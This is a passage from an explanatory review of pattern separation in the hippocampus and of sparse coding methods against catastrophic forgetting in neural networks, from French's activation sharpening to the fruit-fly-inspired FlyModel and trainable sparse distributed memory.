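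Smulders and Cheng (2025), in *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?*, argue that the barcode appears only once the bird starts to retrieve the seed. They think the site prompts the memory, rather than the barcode guiding the bird to the site. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* links the finding to pattern completion by proposing that barcodes help a recurrent network bind the parts of a memory.

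Chettih and colleagues showed that a hippocampus can use codes with very little overlap for neighbouring places. They recorded from the anterior hippocampus of a bird and did not record the input to the neurons, so their result does not show that a dentate gyrus creates these codes.

### Lesions, silencing and similar objects

Researchers damage or silence the dentate gyrus to test whether animals need it to tell similar things apart. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which animals with dentate lesions had trouble distinguishing locations that were close together but not those far apart. Animals with CA1 lesions did not have this trouble. Blocking plasticity in the dentate gyrus also impaired discrimination between similar surroundings.

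Amer and Davachi describe an experiment in which rats smelled a sample odor and then had to recognize it among odors of varying similarity. Rats with lesions of the dentate gyrus did as well as healthy rats after a 15-second delay, but much worse after 60 seconds, especially when the odors were very similar. The lesioned rats could evidently still smell the difference, so the dentate gyrus seems to matter for remembering it.

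Experiments that temporarily change activity in the dentate gyrus mostly support its role in pattern separation. In experiments that Colón and colleagues list, lowering dentate activity impaired discrimination between similar contexts, and raising it improved discrimination. But in mice given a stress hormone that made their fear spread to other places, suppressing the dentate cells marked as part of the fear memory reduced the spread. More dentate activity is therefore not always better, and the outcome may depend on which cells are active.

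In *Between similarity and difference*, de Castro Araujo, Parente and colleagues (2025) had undamaged rats distinguish Lego objects that shared about 25%, 50% or 75% of their features. More inhibitory neurons in the granule cell layer were active when the objects were more alike, which fits the idea that inhibition keeps the dentate code sparse. But they analyzed the brains only of rats that had succeeded at the task, so we can't tell from these data whether weaker inhibition is associated with failure.

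The closest human equivalent of a dentate lesion study is a single patient with rare damage limited to the dentate gyrus. Amer and Davachi report that the patient recognized repeated pictures and rejected entirely new ones as well as healthy people did, but was severely impaired at rejecting "lures", new pictures that closely resemble old ones.

A general weakness of this kind of evidence is that similar items are harder to tell apart than dissimilar ones, so a modest loss of memory for detail could show up there first, even if pattern separation were intact. The rodent results are more persuasive because several methods give consistent results. For people, Zhou, Graves and colleagues say in a conference abstract, *RNS recording and stimulation reveals hippocampal differentiation of similar memories*, that there is limited evidence that the hippocampus is necessary for pattern separation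 at all.

### Similar pictures in the scanner

Bakker and colleagues published the first evidence for pattern separation in the human hippocampus in 2008, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Their test relied on adaptation, in which a brain region usually responds less to a picture when it appears again. The response to a lure, a picture similar to an earlier one, should drop if the region processes it as a repeat and stay high if the region processes it as new.

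Participants judged whether pictured objects belonged indoors or outdoors. In a region that included the dentate gyrus and CA3, the response to lures, which resembled objects shown earlier, was statistically indistinguishable from the response to new objects. Neighbouring regions of the temporal lobe did not show this. The scans could not separate signals from the dentate gyrus and CA3, but a later study with finer resolution located the effect in the dentate gyrus. According to *Plasticity of hippocampal memories in humans*, later studies varied the similarity of the pictures and found that the response changed nonlinearly with the change in the picture, as separation would predict.

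This response does not establish that the codes are separate, because a region could respond to a lure as new while representing it with mostly the same neurons as the original. Studies that compare patterns of activity across the hippocampus provide more direct evidence. In one that Amer and Davachi describe, patterns for similar scenes were less alike in the hippocampus than in other regions. But each point in an fMRI image averages over a great many neurons, so these patterns cannot show which cells were active.

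### The dispute over single neurons in people

Researchers can record from single neurons in people with epilepsy who have had electrodes implanted in the brain to find the source of their seizures. Certain cells in the temporal lobe, called "concept neurons," fire whenever something evokes a particular person or thing, such as the Eiffel Tower.

Rodrigo Quian Quiroga argued in 2020 that such recordings show no pattern separation in the human hippocampus. In his view, concept neurons themselves encode memories of events, so memories of two dinners with the same friend at different restaurants would share the neurons for the friend. If the friend and each restaurant had the same number of neurons, half the neurons in each memory would be shared. With pattern separation, the two memories would instead have largely unrelated sets of neurons.

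Löffler and Gupta report that published replies argued the evidence does not rule out pattern separation. Finding neurons that generalize shows only that some cells do. Cells that respond very rarely are also easy to miss. At the 0.4% activity that McClelland and Goddard estimated for the rat's dentate gyrus, a cell would respond to one event in 250, and most recording sessions present far fewer distinct events than that.

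Other recordings from patients did find sparse codes. When words were repeated, each hippocampal neuron responded strongly to only a small fraction of them, and each word strongly activated only a small fraction of the neurons. Other regions carried a generic memory signal that did not identify the word. In a later data set, the sparse code appeared only for remembered items that had raised a neuron's firing when the patient first saw them. *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* (Kolibius, Roux and colleagues) also describes neurons tied to individual episodes.

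Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, provide the best recent evidence for Quian Quiroga's view. They recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients, who compared pairs of pictures according to a question such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?". Each session used four pictures and five questions. They found 597 neurons that responded to particular pictures and 200, mostly different neurons, that responded to particular questions. Only 50 neurons (1.6%) responded to a specific combination of picture and question, though about three would be expected by chance. Bausch and colleagues call this "limited pattern separation" and argue that separate codes for items and contexts let people generalize more flexibly.

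In the hippocampus, 26 of 1,136 neurons (2.3%) coded a combination, fewer than a rough calculation predicts if each of the 20 combinations had its own random set of cells. If 0.4% of cells were active each time, as in the rat's dentate gyrus, about 8% would take part in at least one combination. At the 2.5% estimated for CA3, about 40% would. However, a strict statistical threshold would have missed weak responses. The experiment also did not use similar pictures, and Bausch and colleagues had chosen pictures that already drove selective responses, which favours finding neurons for pictures.

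*Cellular code for mnemonic pattern separation in the human hippocampus*, a September 2026 preprint by Kurilenko, Mosher and colleagues, comes closer to a direct test. The team recorded 3,506 neurons in 97 patients during a memory task in which new images resembled old ones closely enough to cause false memories. Some neurons responded differently to new images that patients wrongly recognized and old images they correctly recognized. Others followed the patient's choice, right or wrong. In the hippocampus, activity across the cells predicted whether an image really was old. Kurilenko and colleagues present this as the first established single-cell sign of pattern separation in the human hippocampus.

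That finding weakens the claim that there is no separation. It does not show that the code for a lure overlaps little with the code for the original, because a neuron could signal "new" for many different lures. The human data are consistent with a hippocampus in which many cells generalize and fewer distinguish similar events, but nobody has measured how much the input to the hippocampus overlaps in the same patients.

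### Old memories and new learning

The experiments above mostly test whether an animal or person mistakes something new for something old, not whether new learning damages an old memory. To test that directly, researchers would teach animals one thing, then teach them something similar with normal or reduced pattern separation, and then test their memory of the first.

Experiments that force memories to overlap come closest to testing whether overlap causes interference. In one, cited by Colón and colleagues, Ramirez and colleagues marked the granule cells active in a harmless chamber, then reactivated them with light while the mice received shocks somewhere else. The mice later showed fear in the harmless chamber. Reactivating CA1 cells in the same way did not create this false memory. Colón and colleagues also cite an experiment in which social stress reactivated the dentate cells of an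 earlier fear memory and drove fearful behavior.

The overlap formula predicts this kind of result because the old memory's cells were active during the new learning. The experiments give causal evidence that overlap in the dentate gyrus lets new learning alter old memories. They do not show how often this would happen naturally, or how much the dentate gyrus's own pattern separation prevents it.

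The evidence in people is correlational. Kyle, Stokes and colleagues (2015), in *Successful retrieval of competing spatial environments in humans involves hippocampal pattern separation*, scanned participants as they recalled four virtual environments, some with repeated landmarks or layouts. Most environments had distinct hippocampal patterns, but one that interfered with the others had patterns similar to theirs, and participants recalled it less well. In the study of scenes that Amer and Davachi describe, people whose hippocampal patterns for similar scenes differed more showed less interference between those scenes. Poor recall could just as easily be the cause of less distinct patterns as the result.

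Recordings from chickadees provide a different kind of support. Chettih and colleagues recorded seven more birds as they repeatedly passed the same sites on a circular track, and compared the place code before and after a bird hid each seed. They found no detectable change in the strength, width, location or shape of the place cells' responses. A bird could therefore add many new memories without disturbing the map those memories shared, even though the same neurons encoded both. The barcodes of individual seeds also remained retrievable while the bird hid others. Chettih and colleagues did not compare these memories with ones stored in a more overlapping code, so the recordings cannot show how much of this stability comes from separation.

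## Semi-distributed representations in early connectionist networks

Artificial networks allow a comparison that the chickadee recordings don't. A researcher can train the same network on the same items, varying how much their codes overlap, and measure how much it forgets. Psychologists began doing this soon after McCloskey and Cohen's addition experiment, using neural network models of the mind that they called connectionist networks.

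The psychologist Robert French set out the main argument in 1991, in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*. He claimed that forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap between distributed representations, so reducing the overlap should reduce the forgetting. French thought the trade-off between forgetting and generalization was inevitable, so he looked for codes between local and fully distributed ones.

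He also wanted networks to benefit from extra practice, as people do. An ordinary network that has practised an association 1,000 times forgets it as quickly as one that has practised it 100 times.

### Activation overlap

French defined the activation overlap of two hidden representations as the smaller of their activations at each unit, averaged over all the hidden units. For the representations (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the smaller values are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2, so the activation overlap is 1.2/4 = 0.3. French proposed that the interference between two representations is directly proportional to their activation overlap.

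Judging by the dot product, these two items interfere much more than their activation overlap of 0.3 suggests. The dot product of the two codes is 0.96, and that of the second code with itself is 1.08, so fully correcting the output for the second item shifts the output for the first by 89% of that correction. Activation overlap is low because it averages over all four units, and three of them are nearly silent for both items. Codes with only a few strongly active units can therefore have low activation overlap and still interfere severely, which became a problem for French's method three years later.

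### Two systems that separate by design

French cited two existing systems as evidence that semi-distributed codes work. The first was sparse distributed memory, Pentti Kanerva's mathematical model of human long-term memory, which some modern networks build on.

*Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) describes a memory that stores 1,000-bit words at 1,000-bit addresses. There are about 10^301 possible addresses, far too many to build, so the memory uses a million storage locations with randomly chosen addresses. An ordinary computer memory stores each word at one address, but this memory stores it at every location whose address differs from the word's address in no more than a set number of bits. Two random addresses differ in about 500 bits. With a limit of 450, each word is stored in about 1,000 locations, or 0.1% of the memory.

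Each location has 1,000 counters, one for each bit of a word. To store a word, the memory updates the counters in every selected location, adding one where the word has a 1 and subtracting one where it has a 0. To retrieve the word, the memory selects locations by the same rule, adds up their counters for each bit, and returns a 1 for each bit whose total is above zero.

Two unrelated words share very few locations. Two sets of 1,000 locations out of a million share one on average, by the a²N rule for random patterns. Kanerva's worked example uses a slightly stricter limit of 447 bits, which selects about 445 locations per word. Two words then share 0.2 of a location on average.

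Retrieval becomes less accurate as the memory fills. When the memory holds 10,000 words and retrieves one of them, each total contains 445 copies of the right bit and about 2,000 copies of bits from other words. The bits from other words are as likely to be 1s as 0s, so they mostly cancel out, leaving random noise with a standard deviation of about 53. The expected total is therefore more than eight standard deviations from zero. With 100,000 words, the standard deviation grows to about 155, this distance drops below three standard deviations, and about two bits in a thousand are retrieved incorrectly.

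Kanerva puts the capacity of his sparse distributed memory at roughly 10% of the number of locations and advises storing only 1–5%. French noted that beyond this limit, the memory loses old words and cannot store new ones properly. By contrast, a single new item can disrupt everything an ordinary network trained by backpropagation has learned, even when the network is far from full.

Kanerva's capacity estimate assumes random data, but similar addresses select many of the same locations. In one demonstration, he stored nine copies of a circle drawn on a 16-by-16 grid, each with 20% noise, using each copy as its own address. When he used a tenth noisy copy as a cue, the memory returned a cleaner circle, and using that circle as the next cue produced one with almost no noise. The shared locations had accumulated what the copies had in common, which is a form of generalization. For the same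 reason, different words stored at similar addresses would corrupt each other.

French's second example was ALCOVE, a model of how people learn to sort things into categories. It has a hidden unit for every training example, as Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, explains. Each example is a point in a space whose dimensions are psychological qualities, such as size or brightness, and a hidden unit responds according to how close the current input is to its own example:

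activation = exp(−c × distance)

The constant c sets how quickly a hidden unit's response falls off with distance. With c = 1, the unit has an activation of 0.37 for an input at distance 1 and 0.05 for an input at distance 3. With c = 3, its activation is 0.05 at distance 1.

ALCOVE changes the weights from its hidden units to its category units by error correction, as in an ordinary network. But a new input far from the old examples barely activates the hidden units for those examples, so training on it barely changes those units' weights. *Human Category Learning* (1993) reports that a standard backpropagation network suffered catastrophic forgetting when trained on new examples, while ALCOVE did not. French noted that this protection weakens when each hidden unit responds to a wider range of inputs.

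ALCOVE also learns how much attention to give each dimension, which can reduce overlap between items in different categories and increase it between items in the same category. Kruschke's example has four items at the corners of a square, with the two on the left in one category and the two on the right in the other. If the square has sides of length 1, c = 1, and both dimensions have an attention strength of 1, each item activates its horizontal and vertical neighbours' units equally, at 0.37. Error correction increases attention to the horizontal dimension and reduces it for the vertical one. If the strengths reach 2 and 0, each item activates the unit of its horizontal neighbour, which is in the other category, at only 0.14, and the unit of its vertical neighbour, which is in the same category, at the maximum of 1.

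ALCOVE can stretch its space only along the dimensions it starts with, not diagonally, though people also take longer to learn categories with a diagonal boundary. Neither ALCOVE nor Kanerva's system discovers its own code. Kanerva fixed the addresses of the storage locations in advance, and Kruschke started from a space that already reflected which things people find similar. Kruschke doubted that such a space would be practical for a task like learning the past tenses of verbs. Backpropagation networks were attractive because they learn their own hidden representations, and French wanted them to keep doing so with less overlap.

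### Activation sharpening

His method, activation sharpening, nudges a network towards codes with a few highly active units. For each item, the algorithm does the following:

1. It feeds the item forward to the hidden layer and records the activations.
2. It slightly raises the activations of the k most active hidden units and lowers all the others.
3. It treats the difference between the original and the sharpened activations as an error, and uses it to adjust the weights from the input layer to the hidden layer.
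4. It feeds the item forward again, this time all the way to the output layer.
5. It compares the output with the right answer and adjusts all the weights by ordinary backpropagation.

The formulas for the second step are:

A_new = A_old + α(1 − A_old) for the k most active units

A_new = A_old − αA_old for the other units

Here A is a unit's activation and α is the sharpening factor, which French set to 0.2. If k = 1, the code (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.16, 0.08, 0.92, 0.08). Each pass makes a small change, but over many passes the code approaches one with a single active unit.

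Once most hidden units are nearly inactive for a new item, the delta rule hardly changes their outgoing weights, which protects old items that rely on those units. Sharpening has to happen before the new item disrupts old ones much, so French kept the learning rate at 0.2 or less, which was low relative to the sharpening factor. In preliminary experiments, forgetting decreased further as he lowered the learning rate. Sharpening also continues after the network has learned an item, which French expected to make well-practised items harder to unlearn.

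### The eight-unit experiment

French tested the method on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. The network learned eleven associations, with some overtraining, and then a twelfth. He then tested it on one of the original eleven. Its first answer was always bad, with an average error above 0.5 on outputs that range from 0 to 1, so he measured how many training cycles the network needed to relearn the association, averaged over 20 runs.

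The last two columns of the table are calculated by treating each code as k fully active units chosen at random from eight.

| Units sharpened (k) | Cycles to relearn | Distinct codes available | Average share of active units in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | – | – |
| 1 | 81 | 8 | 13% |
| 2 | 53 | 28 | 25% |
| 3 | 175 | 56 | 38% |
| 4 | 326 | 70 | 50% |
| 5 | 346 | 56 | 63% |

Sharpening two units cut relearning time by more than 80%. Sharpening four or five gave no benefit, and sharpening more made relearning significantly slower. French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the averages for the slowest conditions may be too low. Relearning was generally faster when the activations for the original eleven items overlapped less.

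French suggested choosing the smallest k for which the number of possible codes, "n choose k" for n hidden units, exceeds the number of items. With eight hidden units and eleven items, k = 1 gives too few codes (8) and k = 2 gives enough (28), so the rule picks k = 2, the value that worked best. The rule balances the number of codes against their overlap, since a larger k allows more codes but also makes them overlap more.

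One network is a weak test of the rule, and the result for k = 1 doesn't fit the rule's reasoning very well. Eight codes cannot distinguish eleven items, yet the network with one sharpened unit relearned almost as fast as the best one. The codes were evidently not all-or-nothing, because the other seven units, though much less active, could still carry some information. When the number of items is unknown, French suggested sharpening about log n units, based on earlier work on the capacity of distributed memories. He did not specify the base of the logarithm. For n = 8, the natural logarithm gives about 2 and the base-2 logarithm gives 3, and in his experiment relearning took 53 cycles with two sharpened units and 175 with three.

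The experiment shows that a network can learn codes that make forgotten material easier to relearn. It does not show that sharpening prevents forgetting, because French measured relearning and reported no exceptions to the network's poor answers beforehand. He also expected sharper codes to reduce the network's ability to generalize, a prediction Stephan Lewandowsky later tested.

### Why sharpening failed on larger data sets

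French ran into problems when he tried sharpening on more data. In *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations*, French (1994) argues that a sparse code can leave the hidden layer with too few distinct patterns. A network that has ten hidden units and sharpens one has only ten usable codes, so it will struggle to learn fifteen categories. In his smallest example, a network with two hidden units has to give three inputs three different answers. An ordinary network learns this easily by using intermediate activations, but a network limited to the codes (0, 1) and (1, 0) cannot learn it.

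Sharpening can also make the output less informative. French described a network with three hidden and five output units that learns three items, each of which turns on a different output unit. If each item has its own hidden unit, the weights to the two unused output units all become strongly negative. Those units then stay off for every input, so the network can no longer use them to distinguish new inputs.

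For a larger test, French used the votes and party membership of 50 members of the US Congress from a 1984 data set. A network with 16 input units, ten hidden units and one output unit learned to predict each member's party from their votes. He then trained it on ten invented "mavericks", who voted like Democrats on six key issues but called themselves Republicans, or the reverse. This is hard because the mavericks resemble the original members but need the opposite answer. After this training, the network had completely forgotten the original 50.

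Sparse codes made this worse. With fewer than four units sharpened, the network took longer to relearn the original members than one trained by ordinary backpropagation. With four, relearning time fell to the ordinary level. Under French's 1991 rule, k would be 3 for 50 members, because ten hidden units give only 45 codes at k = 2 but 120 at k = 3. In this case, following the rule would make relearning slower than ordinary backpropagation does.

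French attributed the failure to the weakness of activation overlap as a measure. After sharpening two units, the average codes for Democrats and Republicans had low activation overlap, but mostly because the same units were inactive in both. The remaining overlap was in a few highly active units that both parties used. Training on the mavericks changed the weights of those units and disrupted the answers for both parties, and few other active units could compensate.

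The four-unit example from earlier shows how sharpening can produce this, since it makes each code sparser regardless of whether that code differs from the others. Both codes are most active at the third unit, so sharpening one unit pushes both towards (0, 0, 1, 0). If they get there, their activation overlap falls from 0.30 to 0.25, even though the codes are now identical and correcting one item shifts the other by 100% of the correction, up from 89%.

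French concluded that the separation between competing representations predicts forgetting better than activation overlap does. High separation implies low overlap, but the reverse does not hold. He thought overlap had seemed to explain the earlier results because reducing it had often also increased separation. The conclusion narrows his 1991 claim but fits the dot-product formula, in which only units active in both representations contribute to interference.

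### Codes that are both distributed and separate

French's solution was context biasing, which tries to use as much of the hidden layer as possible while keeping codes for conflicting items apart. The network has to remember only the previous item's hidden code and right answer. After ordinary training on a new item, the algorithm calculates σ, the fraction of output bits in which the new right answer differs from the previous one. It then moves each hidden activation of the new item away from its value for the previous item:

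A_new becomes A_new + σβ(1 − A_new) if A_new is at least as high as A_previous

A_new becomes (1 − σβ)A_new if A_new is lower than A_previous

The constant β, usually 0.2 or 0.5, sets the strength of the push. As in sharpening, the algorithm then adjusts the weights from the input layer to move the network towards the new code. Suppose two hidden units had activations of 0.6 and 0.4 for the previous item and 0.7 and 0.3 for the new one. If the answers are opposite, σ = 1, and with β = 0.5 the new activations become 0.85 and 0.15. If the answers are the same, σ = 0 and the activations stay at 0.7 and 0.3.

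Context biasing therefore targets harmful overlap, as ALCOVE's attention does, while sharpening treats all overlap alike. Context biasing also doesn't limit the number of active units. In the Congress network, the codes for Democrats and Republicans spread across the whole hidden layer but were well separated, and relearning took less than half as long as with ordinary backpropagation. The network also learned the original members somewhat faster.

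This result calls for caution because French chose the data set for the failure of sparse codes on it, and he again measured relearning rather than retention. In a preliminary experiment, he presented all the Republicans and then all the Democrats, and relearning times were similar. That is surprising, because the correct answer is the same within each party, so σ is zero there and the rule acts only when the sequence switches parties. French did not explain why the benefit persisted.

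French's *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* describes a related technique, prototype biasing, in which a second network learns a typical hidden code for each correct answer. The main network then pulls each new item's hidden code towards the typical code for its answer and pushes it away from the previous item's code. French thought a pair of networks, one like the neocortex and one like the hippocampus, might eventually prove necessary. He presented context biasing as a way to get some of the same benefit from a single network.

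### Starting with knowledge

French and the others changed the learning algorithm or the architecture, but another remedy changed neither. Hetherington and Seidenberg had already argued that the collapse in the addition experiment was largely due to the training scheme rather than the network. By 1993, Phil Hetherington and Ken McRae were working on a different feature of those experiments, the networks' random starting weights and lack of prior knowledge.

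At a workshop that year, Hetherington described networks that had first trained on many items of the same type as the ones they would learn later. When such a network then learned one set of items after another, interference almost disappeared, as measured by how quickly it relearned the first set. The earlier knowledge shaped how the network represented new items, and their hidden codes overlapped less than in a network without pretraining. Pretraining produced the separation that French was trying to build in with extra rules.

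Hetherington also reported that interference fell substantially with a simpler remedy, in which the network keeps training on the most recent items while it learns new ones.

The pretraining result means that experiments that start with untrained networks can greatly overstate how much a pretrained network will forget. Pretraining also reduces forgetting in much larger networks. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (also listed as *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*), compared pretrained networks with ones trained from scratch, using both image-recognition networks and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The large pretrained networks were significantly more resistant to forgetting, and resistance improved steadily as the models and their pretraining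 data grew.

How well prior knowledge protects a network from interference depends on the new material. Hetherington's networks had trained on items of the same type as the new ones, so their earlier training was relevant. Prior knowledge did not protect the network that McClelland and colleagues trained on facts about penguins, because those facts contradicted what the network had learned about birds and they presented them alone.

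A language model begins fine-tuning with a great deal of knowledge, so most new skills should disturb it less than learning the twos disturbed the addition network. Training that contradicts earlier learning, such as examples in which the model complies with harmful requests, is closer to the penguin case. The model also learns refusals late, during safety alignment. Pretraining may keep the codes for refusals apart from the codes for later skills, but Hetherington's result doesn't establish this because it concerned successive items of one type.

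## Sparse activations in deep networks

French's small networks had too few hidden units for sparse codes to distinguish many items. Deep networks have far more units. A layer of 10,000 units with ten active at a time has about 10^33 possible patterns, so it can keep 99.9% of its units inactive and still distinguish many items. The harder problem is still to make items with conflicting answers activate different units.

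### Keeping most units silent

Designers of deep networks have four main ways to make activity sparse:

- Top-k activation is the k-winners-take-all rule applied to a layer of an artificial network.
- Local competition divides the layer into small groups and keeps only the strongest unit in each. With groups of two, up to half of the units stay active, so the code is only mildly sparse.
- A sparsity penalty adds a term to the training error that grows with hidden activity. Training then pushes activations towards zero, but nothing fixes how many units a given input activates.
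- A fixed random expansion passes the input through random, untrained connections to a much larger layer and then applies top-k, as models of the dentate gyrus do.

In a top-k layer, an item changes only the weights into and out of its winning units. The delta rule leaves a silent unit's outgoing weights unchanged. Backpropagation also leaves its incoming weights unchanged, because it adjusts them according to how much the unit affected the error, and a unit set to zero had no effect. If 256 inputs feed 10,000 hidden units with ten winners, and the hidden units feed ten outputs, one item changes 10 × (256 + 10) = 2,660 of the 2.66 million weights, or 0.1%. With a fixed random expansion, the incoming weights never change, so the item adjusts only the winners' outgoing weights.

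Together, though, the many items in a task can activate every unit. If each of 10,000 images activated ten of the 10,000 units at random, on average fewer than one unit would never be activated. A sparse layer protects an old class only if images tend to share active units within a class but not across classes.

### A model of the fruit fly

*Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies* (Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha, 2021) describes a fruit fly circuit that seems to work this way and turns it into a learning algorithm called the FlyModel. The paper was published in 2023 as *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting With Associative Learning*.

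A fly encodes an odor in the firing rates of about 50 types of neuron. These connect to about 2,000 Kenyon cells in a region called the mushroom body, and each Kenyon cell adds up signals from about six of the 50 types, chosen roughly at random. The Kenyon cells all excite one large inhibitory neuron, which suppresses them in return. Only the most active 5%, about 100 cells, keep firing, so two unrelated odors share about five active cells.

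The Kenyon cells connect to output neurons that drive behavior such as approach or avoidance. If the fly gets a shock while it smells an odor, dopamine weakens the synapses from that odor's Kenyon cells to the "approach" neuron. The synapses from the same cells to the "avoid" neuron do not change, and neither do any synapses from silent cells.

The FlyModel copies both parts. Its first layer is a fixed random expansion to about 40 times the size of the input, followed by top-k. Its output layer has one unit per class, and for each training item the weights change as follows:

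w becomes w + β·φ for weights from active hidden units to the correct class

All other weights stay the same

Here φ is the activation of the hidden unit, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and β is the learning rate. The weights cannot exceed 1. Shen and colleagues call this learning rule partial freezing. The model strengthens the weights to the correct class, whereas the fly weakens the weights to the wrong one. With more than two classes, the fly's method would have to weaken the weights to every wrong class, which would cause more interference.

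The rule has no error term, so it strengthens the weights even when the network's answer is already right. Training on a new item B never lowers an old item A's score for A's own class. It can only raise A's score for B's class, by β·(φ(A)·φ(B)). The network misclassifies A only if that score exceeds the score for A's own class.

Shen and colleagues compared the rule with the perceptron, which changes weights only after a mistake, raising those of the correct class and lowering those of the class it wrongly chose. They proved that a perceptron can forget even when one set of weights would classify everything correctly. The smallest case of their construction has three classes with one item each, and every pair of items shares one active unit: (1,1,0,0), (1,0,1,0) and (1,0,0,1).

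1. The perceptron learns the first item by setting the weights of class 1 to (1,1,0,0).
2. The second item scores 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 2, which is a mistake. The perceptron sets the weights of class 2 to (1,0,1,0) and subtracts the same values from class 1, leaving (0,1,−1,0). The first item now scores 1 for both classes, so the network can no longer tell which is right.
3. The third item does the same to class 2. Both old items now tie with class 3.

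Under the FlyModel's rule, each class keeps its own item as its weights. Each item scores 2 for its own class and 1 for the others, so all three answers stay correct. The rule could still fail if one class had far more training items than another, because its weights would grow larger and it could outscore the other class on items that overlap with it. The cap on the weights limits this.

Partial freezing works when items resemble their own class, on average, more than they resemble any other. Raw inputs often do not meet this condition, but sparse coding makes it easier to meet. For a version with dense random connections, Shen and colleagues give the overlap between two codes as roughly a^(1−s), where a is the fraction of units active and s is the similarity of the inputs on a scale up to 1:

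| Similarity of the inputs | Overlap at 5% activity | Overlap at 1% activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 74% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 10% |
| 0 | 5% | 1% |

These values are close to those O'Reilly and McClelland's formula gives for the hippocampus. Shen and colleagues' theorem guarantees perfect learning if each class consists of at most four typical examples and codes from different examples overlap by less than a quarter. By O'Reilly and McClelland's formula, the overlap stays below a quarter for inputs with a similarity of up to about 0.54 at 5% activity and up to about 0.70 at 1% activity.

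### What the fly model scored

The main test used MNIST-20, which combines ten classes of handwritten digits with ten classes of clothing. The networks learned two classes at a time and had to choose among all the classes seen so far, a set-up called class-incremental learning. The FlyModel had 84 inputs, 3,200 hidden units and 20 outputs, with 160 hidden units active per image, so each image changed at most 160 of the 64,000 output weights. Shen and colleagues also measured memory loss, the drop in accuracy on a pair of classes from when the network learned the pair to the end of training.

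| Method | How it protects old classes | Accuracy after 10 classes | Average memory loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyModel | Sparse code and partial freezing | 86% | 7 points |
| Brain-inspired replay | Generates activity patterns like those of old classes | 77% | 42 points |
| Gradient episodic memory | Stores some old examples and checks updates against them | 69% | 24 points |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Penalizes changes to weights that mattered for old classes | 58% | 27 points |
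| Standard network | No protection | 19% | Nearly 100 points |

The standard network's 19% is about what it would score if it correctly classified only the last two of the ten classes. After training on all 20 classes, the FlyModel was 75% accurate, 11 points below a network trained on all the classes together. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes of photographs, it was 41% accurate, 13 points below joint training and at least 15 points above the other methods.

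Shen and colleagues also tested the two parts of the design separately. With a sparse code, replacing partial freezing with ordinary error-driven training of the output layer lowered final accuracy on MNIST-20 from 75% to 54%. With a dense code, accuracy averaged 7% with either learning rule, barely better than guessing among 20 classes. Sparse coding therefore accounted for most of the gain in accuracy, and partial freezing helped only when the code was sparse.

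These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and the test left out the hardest part of continual learning. Separate networks, pretrained on other images, had already converted each picture into useful features, so the FlyModel learned only the links from a fixed code to the class labels. Shen and colleagues say that this was their aim, and that associative learning is not enough without good representations.

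A more recent test also trained only the output weights, but used a stronger feature network. Zou, Zang and Ji (2025), in *Structural features of the fly olfactory circuit mitigate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, attached the fly circuit to a frozen vision transformer, an image network already trained on millions of pictures. The circuit expanded the transformer's 768 features to 30,000 units. With plain gradient descent in the output layer, adding the circuit raised accuracy by 22% on CIFAR-100, 25% on a set of 200 bird species and 7% on a mixed set of 50 classes. With synaptic intelligence, which like EWC protects important weights, the gains were 8%, 15% and 5%.

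Zou and colleagues also varied the circuit, using simulated odors. Sparser activity reduced forgetting but made new odors harder to learn, because fewer units were available to learn each one. Accuracy peaked at about 1% activity, compared with 5% in the fly. Expanding the layer improved both retention and new learning, but the benefit levelled off once the layer was about 40 times the size of the input, which is also the ratio in the fly.

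### Sparse distributed memory as a trainable layer

The FlyModel's hidden units never adapt to the data. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (Bricken, Davies and colleagues, 2023) develops a sparse layer whose units do. It starts from Kanerva's memory, in which each storage location has a fixed random address. Real images occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, so most random addresses lie far from any image and the memory never uses them. Bricken and colleagues therefore let training move the addresses, which become the incoming weights of hidden units. They also replaced Kanerva's fixed distance limit with top-k, so that every input selects the same number of units.

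Their top-k rule subtracts the activation of the strongest loser from every winner. If four units have activations of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 and k = 2, the result is 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The more usual version would leave the winners at 0.9 and 0.7. The layer also has these constraints:

- The network scales every input and every unit's incoming weights to length 1, so a unit's activation measures only how well its weights match the input's direction.
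- The units have no bias, a constant that would make some easier to activate than others.
- All weights are positive or zero.

A top-k layer tends to leave many units permanently silent, or "dead", because the units that happen to start near the data are always among the k most active and the others never learn. New classes then have to overwrite the few units that work. Bricken and colleagues avoided this by starting with every unit active and gradually lowering k. If k fell in equal steps from 1,000 units to ten over 100 passes through the data, it would be 505 after 50 passes. They took the idea from newborn neurons, which the neurotransmitter GABA excites at first and inhibits later.

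Training had three stages. First, a feature network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then stayed frozen. Next, the sparse layer trained on the same photographs, each represented by 256 features, while k fell to its target. Finally, Bricken and colleagues reset the output weights and trained the layer on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, two classes at a time. They ran 2,000 passes through each pair of classes to encourage forgetting.

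The network, with ten of its 10,000 hidden units active, ended with 71% accuracy across all ten classes. A standard network scored 21%, EWC 65%, and the best of the other weight-protecting methods 67%. A network that learned all ten classes together reached 93%. Adding EWC raised the sparse network's accuracy to 86%, which Bricken and colleagues believed was the best result at the time without replay. The two defenses complement each other because top-k limits which units learn and EWC limits which of their weights change.

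The FlyModel scored 82% in the same test, well above the trainable layer on its own. Fixed incoming weights cannot be overwritten by new training, so there is less reason to train the next layer when a good frozen network supplies its features. With only 1,000 units, the two designs tied at 70%, and the trainable layer used a single winner per image.

### Sparse activity was not enough

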